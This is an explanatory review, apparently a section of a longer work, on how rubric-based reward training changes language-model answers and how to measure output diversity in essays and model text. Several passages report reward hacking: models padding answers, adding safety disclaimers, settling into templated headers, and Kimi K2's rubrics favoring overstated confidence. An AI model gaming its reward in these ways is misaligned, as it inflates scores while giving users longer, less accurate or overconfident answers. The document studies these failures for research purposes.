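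### Rewarding presence and penalizing faults

Mahmoud and colleagues think the main problem is that their rubrics mostly reward a model for what it includes. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and 8.6 percent went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid a fault. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

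The trained model changed as one would expect from this imbalance. It met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6 percent, while its score on the criteria about faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer and rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

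The researchers stress that this evidence is correlational. Answers became longer, more complete and worse overall during training, but something other than the rubric's weighting could have caused all three changes. A proper test would train models on the same questions, using rubrics that give different shares of their weight to faults.

Adding prohibitions to a rubric could reward empty answers. *Rubricon* flags criteria that only forbid something, because an answer that says nothing passes them automatically. For example, it suggests replacing a ban on inventing data with a requirement for a calculation that uses the values in the question.

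### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the way rubric scores are combined. Most rubric rewards are sums, so a model that misses the most important criterion can make up the points on others. ACT's scoring also lets a student offset weak organization with good grammar, but a badly organized essay does less harm than medical advice that fails to send someone to a hospital.

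The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way, three times, and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set agreed by physicians, which checks things such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In repeat runs, most of the fall came within the first 50 training steps. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text.

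The incentive to game the rubric was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

ProRubric sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. The judge gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", for instance by delaying urgent care. Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up half of a rubric. In an ordinary sum, meeting one of them always adds a sixth of the total reward. In a group, it adds, on average, half the total reward multiplied by the chance that the answer also meets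 the other two. If the model meets each of those 10 percent of the time, independently, the gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005. If it meets each of them 90 percent of the time, the gain is 0.405. The model therefore earns little for meeting isolated criteria and a lot for completing a group.

| Medical training | Score on each question's criteria | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
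| Ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

The length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding them up caused some of it. Having the judge give one holistic score worked about as well as ProRubric.

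But the table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Under the extra criterion, the model had to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding this criterion to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. Combining it with ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 43.1, and combining it with the single holistic score gave 44.1. The researchers don't count it as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That's fair when comparing methods, but the improvement suggests that the original rubrics were missing something important. Even with the best combination, the model scored lower on the physicians' criteria than it did at the start.

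Schools have tried similar rules. The professor who capped a project's grade at a D if it lacked primary sources used something like a failure clause. England's 2016 writing framework required every item on its list, and critics blamed it for stories overloaded with semicolons. Grouping could have the same effect on a model if some criteria in a group don't suit the question. Other researchers change the criteria rather than the grouping. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some criteria during training.

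### Writing improved

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested science, dialogue and writing, and trained a separate model for each subject. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored answers in every subject on four general criteria, such as whether they included only helpful material. Two judges who did not see the rubrics also compared answers from before and after training. The percentages leave out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

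| Subject | Change in general score (out of 100) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to essays. Ordinary rubric training improved the model's writing by every measure in the table, and the researchers don't know why the decline didn't occur in writing. One possible reason is that merely naming an item earned almost no credit under the writing rubrics. The untrained model may also have written so poorly that almost any sensible training would have helped. The judges assessed each piece separately, so these results don't show whether the trained model's pieces had become more alike.

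The science row shows how much the result can depend on the choice of judge. Both judges read the same answers, which had become more complete but more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Either judgment could be right for some readers, and neither study had scientists or doctors compare the trained models' answers with the original models' answers. Both studies did check their judges against human experts on other answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). That makes it a reasonable stand-in for one doctor, but it could still share blind spots with the judges used in training.

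### Confident answers in Kimi K2

All of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. A more capable model might find more of a judge's weaknesses, but its developer can also use a better judge, so it's hard to say which way the results would change.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, offers some evidence from a much larger model. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and on open-ended tasks it judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs with the help of rubrics. Two rules, included specifically to prevent reward hacking, barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question and from explaining why they were good answers. The second rule targets the same self-praise that CHERRL's model took more than 450 steps to exploit.

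Moonshot admits in its Kimi K2 report that its rubrics may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The rubrics reward a single, clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation, and according to the report they also penalize disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong". As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. A school rubric that requires a clear thesis gives an undecided student a similar reason to hide their doubts. The report doesn't measure how often Kimi K2 overstates its certainty, or how much of this is due to the rubrics rather than the rest of its training.

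## How to measure diversity in essays and model outputs

Suppose eight students answer NAEP's question about voting, and all argue, in different words, that a single vote can decide an election. Another eight give eight different reasons, but use the same five-paragraph structure and many of the same stock phrases. Which group is more diverse depends on whether diversity means variety of wording, structure, ideas or viewpoint. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate diversity of form from diversity of content. To test whether a measure detects diversity of content, they had people write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both, so that a measure that detects only wording can't distinguish the two kinds of set.

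The result also depends on whose texts one compares. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints five answers from GPT-4o to a question about the best car to get in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. Each of them would probably have repeated their choice if asked five times, so the model was about as consistent as one person and much less varied than eight. Ten models would look varied as a group if each recommended a different car, even if each model gave the same answer every time.

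For rubrics, the sets to compare are student essays written with and without the rubric, or a model's answers before and after training, always on the same prompt. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), which covers stories that people and AI wrote together, defines a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to other stories from the same prompt, experimental condition and round of revision.

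### Repeated wording

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The simplest measure of diversity pools all the essays and calculates

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If the essays contain 10,000 three-word sequences and 8,000 of them are different, distinct-3 is 0.8. Because the essays are pooled, a student who keeps repeating one phrase lowers the score just as several students who share a phrase do.

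Longer texts also score lower, because word sequences repeat more as a text grows. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, added up the ratios for n = 1 to 4, so the maximum score was 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. The same journalists wrote both, so the difference doesn't measure how varied their writing was.

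A corrected version, which *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sets out, divides the number of different n-grams by the number one would expect from random draws:

expected number = V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^N)

Here N is the total number of n-grams in the texts and V is the number of possible n-grams. The formula reduces the bias but probably doesn't remove it, because it treats every n-gram as equally likely, and writers use some far more than others.

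Self-BLEU compares each essay with all the others using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts.

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(one essay, all the other essays)

A higher self-BLEU score means the essays are more similar. Shaib and colleagues found that self-BLEU depends little on length, which is an advantage. But it misses paraphrases such as "One vote can decide an election" and "races sometimes turn on a single ballot", which share no n-grams.

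The compression ratio relies on the fact that repetitive files shrink more:

compression ratio = size of all the essays in one file / size of the compressed file

The compression ratio is quick to calculate and closely tracks the distinct-n family, but it shares that family's problem with length. Full news articles had a ratio of 2.62 and their opening sentences 2.37, so the longer texts again looked less diverse. The usual program, gzip, searches for repeats only within about the last 32,000 characters, or roughly ten 500-word essays. Two identical essays at opposite ends of a large file therefore barely affect the ratio.

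Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing the file makes the compression ratio a rough measure of shared sentence patterns. In Shaib and colleagues' data, this version found more differences between human-written and model-written summaries than any other measure they tried. It can't show whether every essay puts its thesis first.

### Similar meanings and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. The standard measure of variety in meaning is

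mean embedding distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of essays

The choice of embedding model is fairly arbitrary. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that there are millions of models and that their dimensions have no clear interpretation. The researchers therefore chose several measures in advance, which also stopped them from picking whichever gave the most striking result.

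Averaging over pairs can also hide duplicates. If 100 essays consist of ten completely different texts, each appearing ten times, most pairs still contain two different texts, so the mean distance is 0.91 out of 1. With 20 different texts appearing five times each, the mean distance rises only to 0.96, although there are twice as many different texts to read.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that doubles in this case, from 10 to 20. It starts with a matrix K that lists the similarity of every pair of essays, with 1 for each essay's similarity to itself. Dividing K by the number of essays, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. The eigenvalues (λ) show how the variation is divided among independent patterns. If one is close to 1, the essays are nearly all alike, and if all are equal, the essays have nothing in common. The score is the exponential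 of the eigenvalues' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of different essays. The table works it out for four essays.

| Similarity of the four essays | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wholly unlike | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 | 0.50 |
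| Two identical pairs, unlike each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.9 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 1.42 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the large eigenvalue contributes 0.072 to the entropy and the three small ones together contribute 0.277, for a total of 0.349. The Vendi score is therefore exp(0.349), or 1.42. The measures disagree on the order of the two middle rows, where the two pairs of duplicates have a higher mean distance than the four partly overlapping essays but a lower Vendi score.

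A Vendi score depends on how similar the embedding model rates the essays, so it isn't a count of the ideas in them. If the model gives any two essays about voting a similarity of 0.9, four students with four different arguments will score 1.42. The maximum score is the number of essays, so a class of 30 can't be compared directly with a class of 20.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls how much rare items count. For nine copies of one essay and one completely different essay, the ordinary Vendi score (order 1) is 1.38. It rises to 1.6 at order 0.5 and falls to 1.11 at infinite order. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend small orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for finding duplicates. A small order seems right for studying rubrics, since the worry is partly that rare, unusual essays will disappear.

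### Counting different answers

NoveltyBench counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is not a new answer. The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on them to sort answers into groups. The classifier compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and the answer starts a new group if it matches none of them. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers, usually ten.

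This score ignores the sizes of the groups, so nine answers of one kind and one of another score 2, the same as five of each. It also depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which was right on 79 percent of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text and 71 percent according to its appendix. If a classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers a fifth of the time, and its errors were independent, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average. The true error rate on such pairs is probably lower, because one model averaged only 1.76. But many of the leading models of early 2025 averaged between two and three, and a few mistakes matter a lot when scores are that low.

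### Token entropy

Machine-learning papers often report token entropy, which comes from the model's own probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each point in the text,

token entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers every token the model could write next and p is the probability of each. Researchers average this over the text. It is 0 bits if the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit if it is choosing evenly between two.

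Average token entropy can fall sharply while ideas stay as varied as before. Suppose a model writes 300-token essays, and the first token determines which of eight equally likely arguments the essay makes. That token has 3 bits of entropy and the other 299 have 1 bit each, so the average is 1.01. If training makes the wording nearly fixed, at 0.1 bits per token, the average falls to 0.11, but the model still makes all eight arguments equally often. If training instead leaves the wording free but eliminates seven of the arguments, the average falls only to 1.00. A developer who tracked average token entropy would therefore worry about the harmless change in wording and miss the loss of seven arguments.

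Raising entropy may not increase variety much either. In *Policy Split* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's entropy from 0.45 to 0.61 bits, but a diversity score for its stories, based on self-BLEU, rose only from 60.3 to 60.7 out of 100. This is weak evidence because the researchers measured entropy on general problems such as mathematics, not on the stories.

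A language model can estimate how predictable an essay is, even though student writers supply no token probabilities. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures how well a language model predicts one text in a set after it has been given all the others. If the texts share a pattern, the model can use it to predict the last one. The calculation works for essays by people and by machines.

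### Nonsense and prompts

Most of these measures give nonsense a high diversity score. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) shuffled the words within each sentence in sets of four. A diversity score based on self-BLEU rose from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100. Mean embedding distance rose only from 26.8 to 27.6, but it was 42.0 for grammatical sentences that made no sense. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can also get a high Vendi score.

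Khoriaty and colleagues multiply their surprise score by a measure of coherence so that incoherent text doesn't score as diverse. This works on pure noise, but with one of the two scoring models they tried, varied texts with scrambled contents scored 0.29, while varied coherent texts scored 0.19. A rubric that leads students to write clear sentences could therefore lower a diversity score just by making their essays less confusing.

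Prompts also limit how much texts can legitimately differ. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tried to allow for this with 51,240 stories by five models, coded for 213 features of plot, character and narration. For each feature category, the study calculates

convergence = (distance for similar prompts − distance for the same prompt) / distance for similar prompts

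The average was 0.41, so two models' stories were about 41 percent closer when the models answered the same prompt than when they answered different prompts on similar subjects.

Much of that 41 percent could still come from the prompt. Even the nearest matched prompts had an average similarity of only 0.67, so stories that shared a prompt also shared details that the others lacked. Sedaghat Payam therefore describes the result as relative to the chosen prompts, not as a tendency of the models. Leaving out the features most closely related to each prompt changed the average only to 0.406, but this removed just two of 213 features. People who answered the same detailed prompt would probably converge too, but the study has no human stories to test this. A better control for the prompt is a second group of writers who answer it under different conditions.

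### Do the measures agree with readers?

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested 12 diversity measures by checking how often each agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between the sets, it picked the second one 87 percent of the time, so they had it rate each set separately, five times. Its ratings matched the choices of five trained annotators 80.6 percent of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.45), which limits how well any measure could do.

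On the main dataset, self-BLEU, which measures word overlap, agreed with GPT-4o 48 to 53 percent of the time, no better than chance, while measures based on embeddings agreed 72 to 81 percent of the time. Most of self-BLEU's errors involved nonsense text. On fluent sentences alone, it was right 64 to 74 percent of the time, and on another dataset it did as well as embeddings. Students and current models mostly write fluently, so word overlap may be more useful for essays than the overall result on the main dataset suggests.

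Readers find it easier to compare texts than to rate a whole set. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) cites Tevet and Berant's finding that people struggle to judge the diversity of more than ten sentences. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) instead showed readers one story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. Two readers agreed on 86 percent of 100 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Three automatic methods matched the readers 77 to 82 percent of the time.

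The quality of the writing makes human judgments of diversity harder to interpret. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared three ways of training a model to write varied stories, including the paper's own method, DivLM. Three people rated five stories as a set for each of 30 prompts.

| Training method | Mean embedding distance | Readers' diversity rating (1–5) | Readers' quality rating (1–5) |
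|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |

DDPO's stories were the most varied by embedding distance, but readers rated them much less varied than DivLM's. Fewer than 2 percent of DDPO's stories were complete in the automatic evaluation. Incoherence may have increased the embedding distances, or readers may have been reluctant to credit bad stories with anything, including variety. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

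Other results are more favorable to simple measures. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports that readers' ratings correlate strongly with both word overlap and embedding similarity. But the methods it compares differ so much (word-overlap scores range from 1 to 33 in one experiment) that almost any measure can rank them. A rubric's effect on essays is likely to be smaller.

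Readers may also disregard repetition that software counts. According to *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), people who compared texts with identical openings tended to ignore the openings and judge the rest. Many students begin by restating the question, so researchers should decide in advance whether to cut those sentences. None of these studies tested measures on argumentative essays, and a measure that works for short stories might not detect that two essays give the same reason in different settings.

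### Variety among good answers

One response to the problem of nonsense is to count only answers that are good enough. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, define

effective diversity = number of different valid answers / number of all answers

They applied this to computer programs, counting a program as valid if it ran without errors and two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test. Stories have no such test, so the researchers had a language model score each story's quality from 0 to 1, then multiplied the difference between two stories by both scores.

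Effective diversity can rise even if good answers become more alike. Suppose a model writes 100 essays, of which 20 are good and each of those makes a different argument. After training, 90 are good, but they make only 30 different arguments between them. Effective diversity has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, and a user who wants many usable essays is better off. But the ratio of different arguments to good essays has fallen from 100 percent to 33 percent. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs written by models trained on people's preferences. The programs repeated one another more often but were valid much more often.

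The second comparison tests whether a rubric narrows good writing, and it needs the same number of essays in each set. A set of 90 essays will contain more repeats than a set of 20 by the same writer, so researchers should draw 20 essays at random from the 90, several times, and average the results.

NoveltyBench combines quality and variety in one score by modeling a user who reads one answer at a time and has an 80 percent chance of asking for the next. Each answer gets a quality score from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. Later answers count for less because the user is less likely to reach them. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10. The combined score is useful for choosing a model, but it can't show whether training changed quality, variety or both.

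### A protocol for students and models

A study of rubrics could use the same design for both kinds of writer, with the differences shown below.

| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric | Classes that receive it | A copy trained on rubric scores |
| Without the rubric | Classes given other teaching for the same time | A copy trained equally long on overall scores |
| Texts to compare | One essay per student on each prompt | Many essays from each copy on each prompt |

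The classroom groups would come from the randomized trial proposed earlier. For models, the original model is a useful extra comparison, but it would not be enough to separate the rubric's effect from that of further training. Both copies should use the same sampling settings, because these affect how random the output is. Every group needs the same number of essays on each of several prompts, including some that allow more than two positions.

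The instructions should set a narrow range of lengths. Researchers can also cut every essay to the same number of words and repeat the analysis, though this removes conclusions and so may hide a shared ending. Readers who haven't seen the rubric should rate the essays' quality, as in the classroom trial, and researchers should then compare essays with similar ratings. They should also report the results without this matching. If the rubric improves most essays, matching will pair the weakest essays written with it with the strongest written without it, and neither will be typical of their group.

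Before collecting any essays, the researchers should choose at least one measure for each kind of diversity they care about. Self-BLEU would be enough for wording. For structure, readers could record where the thesis appears and how many reasons follow it. They could also list each essay's reasons and position, which would measure ideas and viewpoint more directly than an embedding does. A Vendi score would take less work and could serve as a check on a larger sample.

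Readers could also compare essays the way Thennal D K and Hatzel's readers compared stories. Each reader sees one essay and decides whether it is more like an essay written with the rubric or one written without it. If the rubric moved students to a different but equally varied style, readers would match essays from both groups to their own group more than half the time, and about equally often. If it drew students toward a common middle, readers would match rubric essays to each other, but they might also match essays written without the rubric to rubric essays more often than to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel found something like this with stories. When readers saw a human story, they judged a model's story closer than another person's in 73 percent of cases, though there were only 11 comparisons. About 200 independent judgments for each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting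 a 60–40 preference, and more would be needed if the same essays appeared repeatedly.

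## Whether rubric training makes model outputs more alike

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, simply to write a story. They gave each model five near-identical prompts 1,000 times each, collecting 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5 percent. Claude, Anthropic's model, titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Overall, 88.3 percent of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias" and "clockmaker".

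The 88.3 percent is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these stories. The comparison with human writing is more striking, with "Elias" about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and "lighthouse" more than 500 times as frequent. The words were about as rare in amateur stories on Reddit as in the novels.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every question 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Qwen gave identical answers.

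A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline, pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so much of their high similarity comes from answering the same question, but not all of it.

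Neither study compares its models' answers with human answers. About 90 percent of the metaphors for time from Jiang and colleagues' models mention a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers, then set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Sameness without rubrics

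Rubric rewards are unlikely to be the main cause of the similarity among model outputs. The models Jiang and colleagues studied included versions of GPT-4o and Qwen from November 2024 and January 2025, months before Gunjal and colleagues published their rubric-reward method. Developers may have used rubrics privately before then. But the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 also writes lighthouse stories, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, such as checks of mathematical answers.

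Researchers already knew that post-training reduces the variety of a model's outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, this training made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later studies traced the loss of variety to different stages of post-training, partly because they looked at different tasks.

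Karouzos and colleagues compared the training stages directly, using saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimization), and finally goes through reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the mean embedding distance between them. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the original model's distance.

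| Version of OLMo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from training the model to imitate examples. The Think version learned from 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and restored some of the variety, which suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Instruct had been through both rounds of training.

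In the last row, RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the original model's variety, but its training didn't reward good stories. Its stories were no better than the original model's, winning about half of the comparisons between them. Think and Instruct won more than 97 percent of their comparisons with the original model, but their stories lost 63 percent of the variety. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety on tasks it does reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning alone removed 37 percent of the original variety. Li and colleagues' model, trained on general requests with a learned reward model, lost more than half of its distinct answers. A rubric for stories would reward stories directly, so RL-Zero's result is weak evidence of how such a rubric would affect their variety.

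### Where the lighthouses come from

The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the lighthouses. Of the 78,958 stories they found in the post-training data, only 3,053, about 4 percent, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3 percent in the fine-tuning examples, 8 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data.

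This pattern would make sense if the people or models choosing between answers prefer familiar, inoffensive stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, which anyone could check in the public data, training on the pairs wouldn't teach the model to favor lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno guess that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and that lighthouse keepers are among the safe subjects left over.

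The 4 percent may also understate the influence of these stories. Much of the rest is fan fiction, presumably written for people who asked for particular characters, and it is less relevant when a model is told only to "write a story". Even if the 4 percent is accurate, training that slightly favored these stories could make them dominant. Under the optimal-policy formula with β at 0.05, a kind of story that starts at 4 percent ends up at 88 percent if it scores about 0.26 higher than the alternatives on a scale from 0 to 1.

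A judge with consistent tastes could easily produce a gap like that. Jiang and colleagues had 25 raters compare each of many pairs of answers, and the raters often disagreed about which was better. Language-model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on the answers raters disagreed about. If a judge always sides with the same half of the raters, training treats a matter of taste as a difference in quality. This can happen with preference data or with a vague rubric criterion such as "engaging".

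### A fixed rubric against a changing one

*Rubric Dropout* comes closest to testing rubrics themselves. It compares ordinary rubric training with a version that drops a random 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them fairly. Dropping criteria is meant to stop a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", from earning reward at every step.

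The rubrics themselves require answers to be alike in many ways. One question asks for the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. Its rubric has 16 criteria, one of which requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. Another question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Its rubric requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", although another criterion requires a brief answer. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, any two answers that meet all these criteria will share that heading and phrase, and both will include a numbered list.

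The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the models' answers to separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, in percent.

| | Fixed rubric | Half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, highest score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
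| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, highest score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

With the fixed medical rubrics, both judges gave rising scores at first. The stronger judge's scores peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 percent. The fall was steeper in science, from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. Dropping half the criteria slowed the decline, but that model still lost 16 points from its peak.

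By then, the answers of the model with the fixed rubric were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. The model's average entropy on science prompts over steps 300 to 600 was 0.295 with the fixed rubric, 0.347 with dropout, and 0.356 when the researchers dropped similar criteria together. Entropy in the medical runs followed the same order, with smaller gaps.

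This is good evidence that a model trained too long on a fixed rubric can settle into a template, but much weaker evidence about how alike different answers become. A header is easy to predict the tenth time it appears in an answer, so the fixed-rubric model could have lower entropy because each answer repeats itself, even if two answers to the same question differ as much as before. The researchers say the dropout models' outputs stayed varied, but they measure this by entropy. They don't count different ideas or compare answers to the same prompt.

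Nearly every condition had just one training run, so a gap of 0.05 in entropy might be due to chance. The fall in quality is less likely to be due to chance, because quality also fell in all three ordinary medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Both sides of the dropout experiment used rubrics, so it can show that a changing rubric does less harm than a fixed one, but not how either compares with training on preferences or overall scores.

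Layout may take over partly because rubrics devote more criteria to some qualities than to others. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into the qualities they cover and found that as the total score rose, the scores for some qualities fell. The model favored the qualities that many criteria addressed. If four criteria concern headings and lists and one concerns insight, a model can raise its score more by improving its headings, which are easy to reuse from one answer to the next.

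### Six stories for each prompt

One rubric-training study did compare answers to the same prompt. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models in the ordinary way and with their own method. Early in training, RISE-RL finds important criteria that the model keeps missing and adds up to five of them to the prompt as hints. It then trains the model to produce the improved answers without the hints, and later removes the hints altogether. The reward comes from a rubric throughout.

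To measure variety, the researchers had each model write six responses to each of 32 creative-writing prompts. A language-model judge compared one model's set of six with another's and picked the more varied set. RISE-RL's stories came out 5.8 percent more varied than the untrained model's. For ordinary rubric training, the paper gives a diversity score only in a chart. According to the text, stories from the model trained this way were less coherent and worse in style than the untrained model's.

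The 5.8 percent gain is small. The judge rated each comparison from −3 to +3, where 1 means one set is slightly more diverse, and the researchers converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. If the judge's ratings were consistent across the three models, a 5.8 percent gain corresponds to an average advantage of only about 0.1 on the original scale. It is safer to conclude that RISE-RL preserved the model's existing variety than that it added much.

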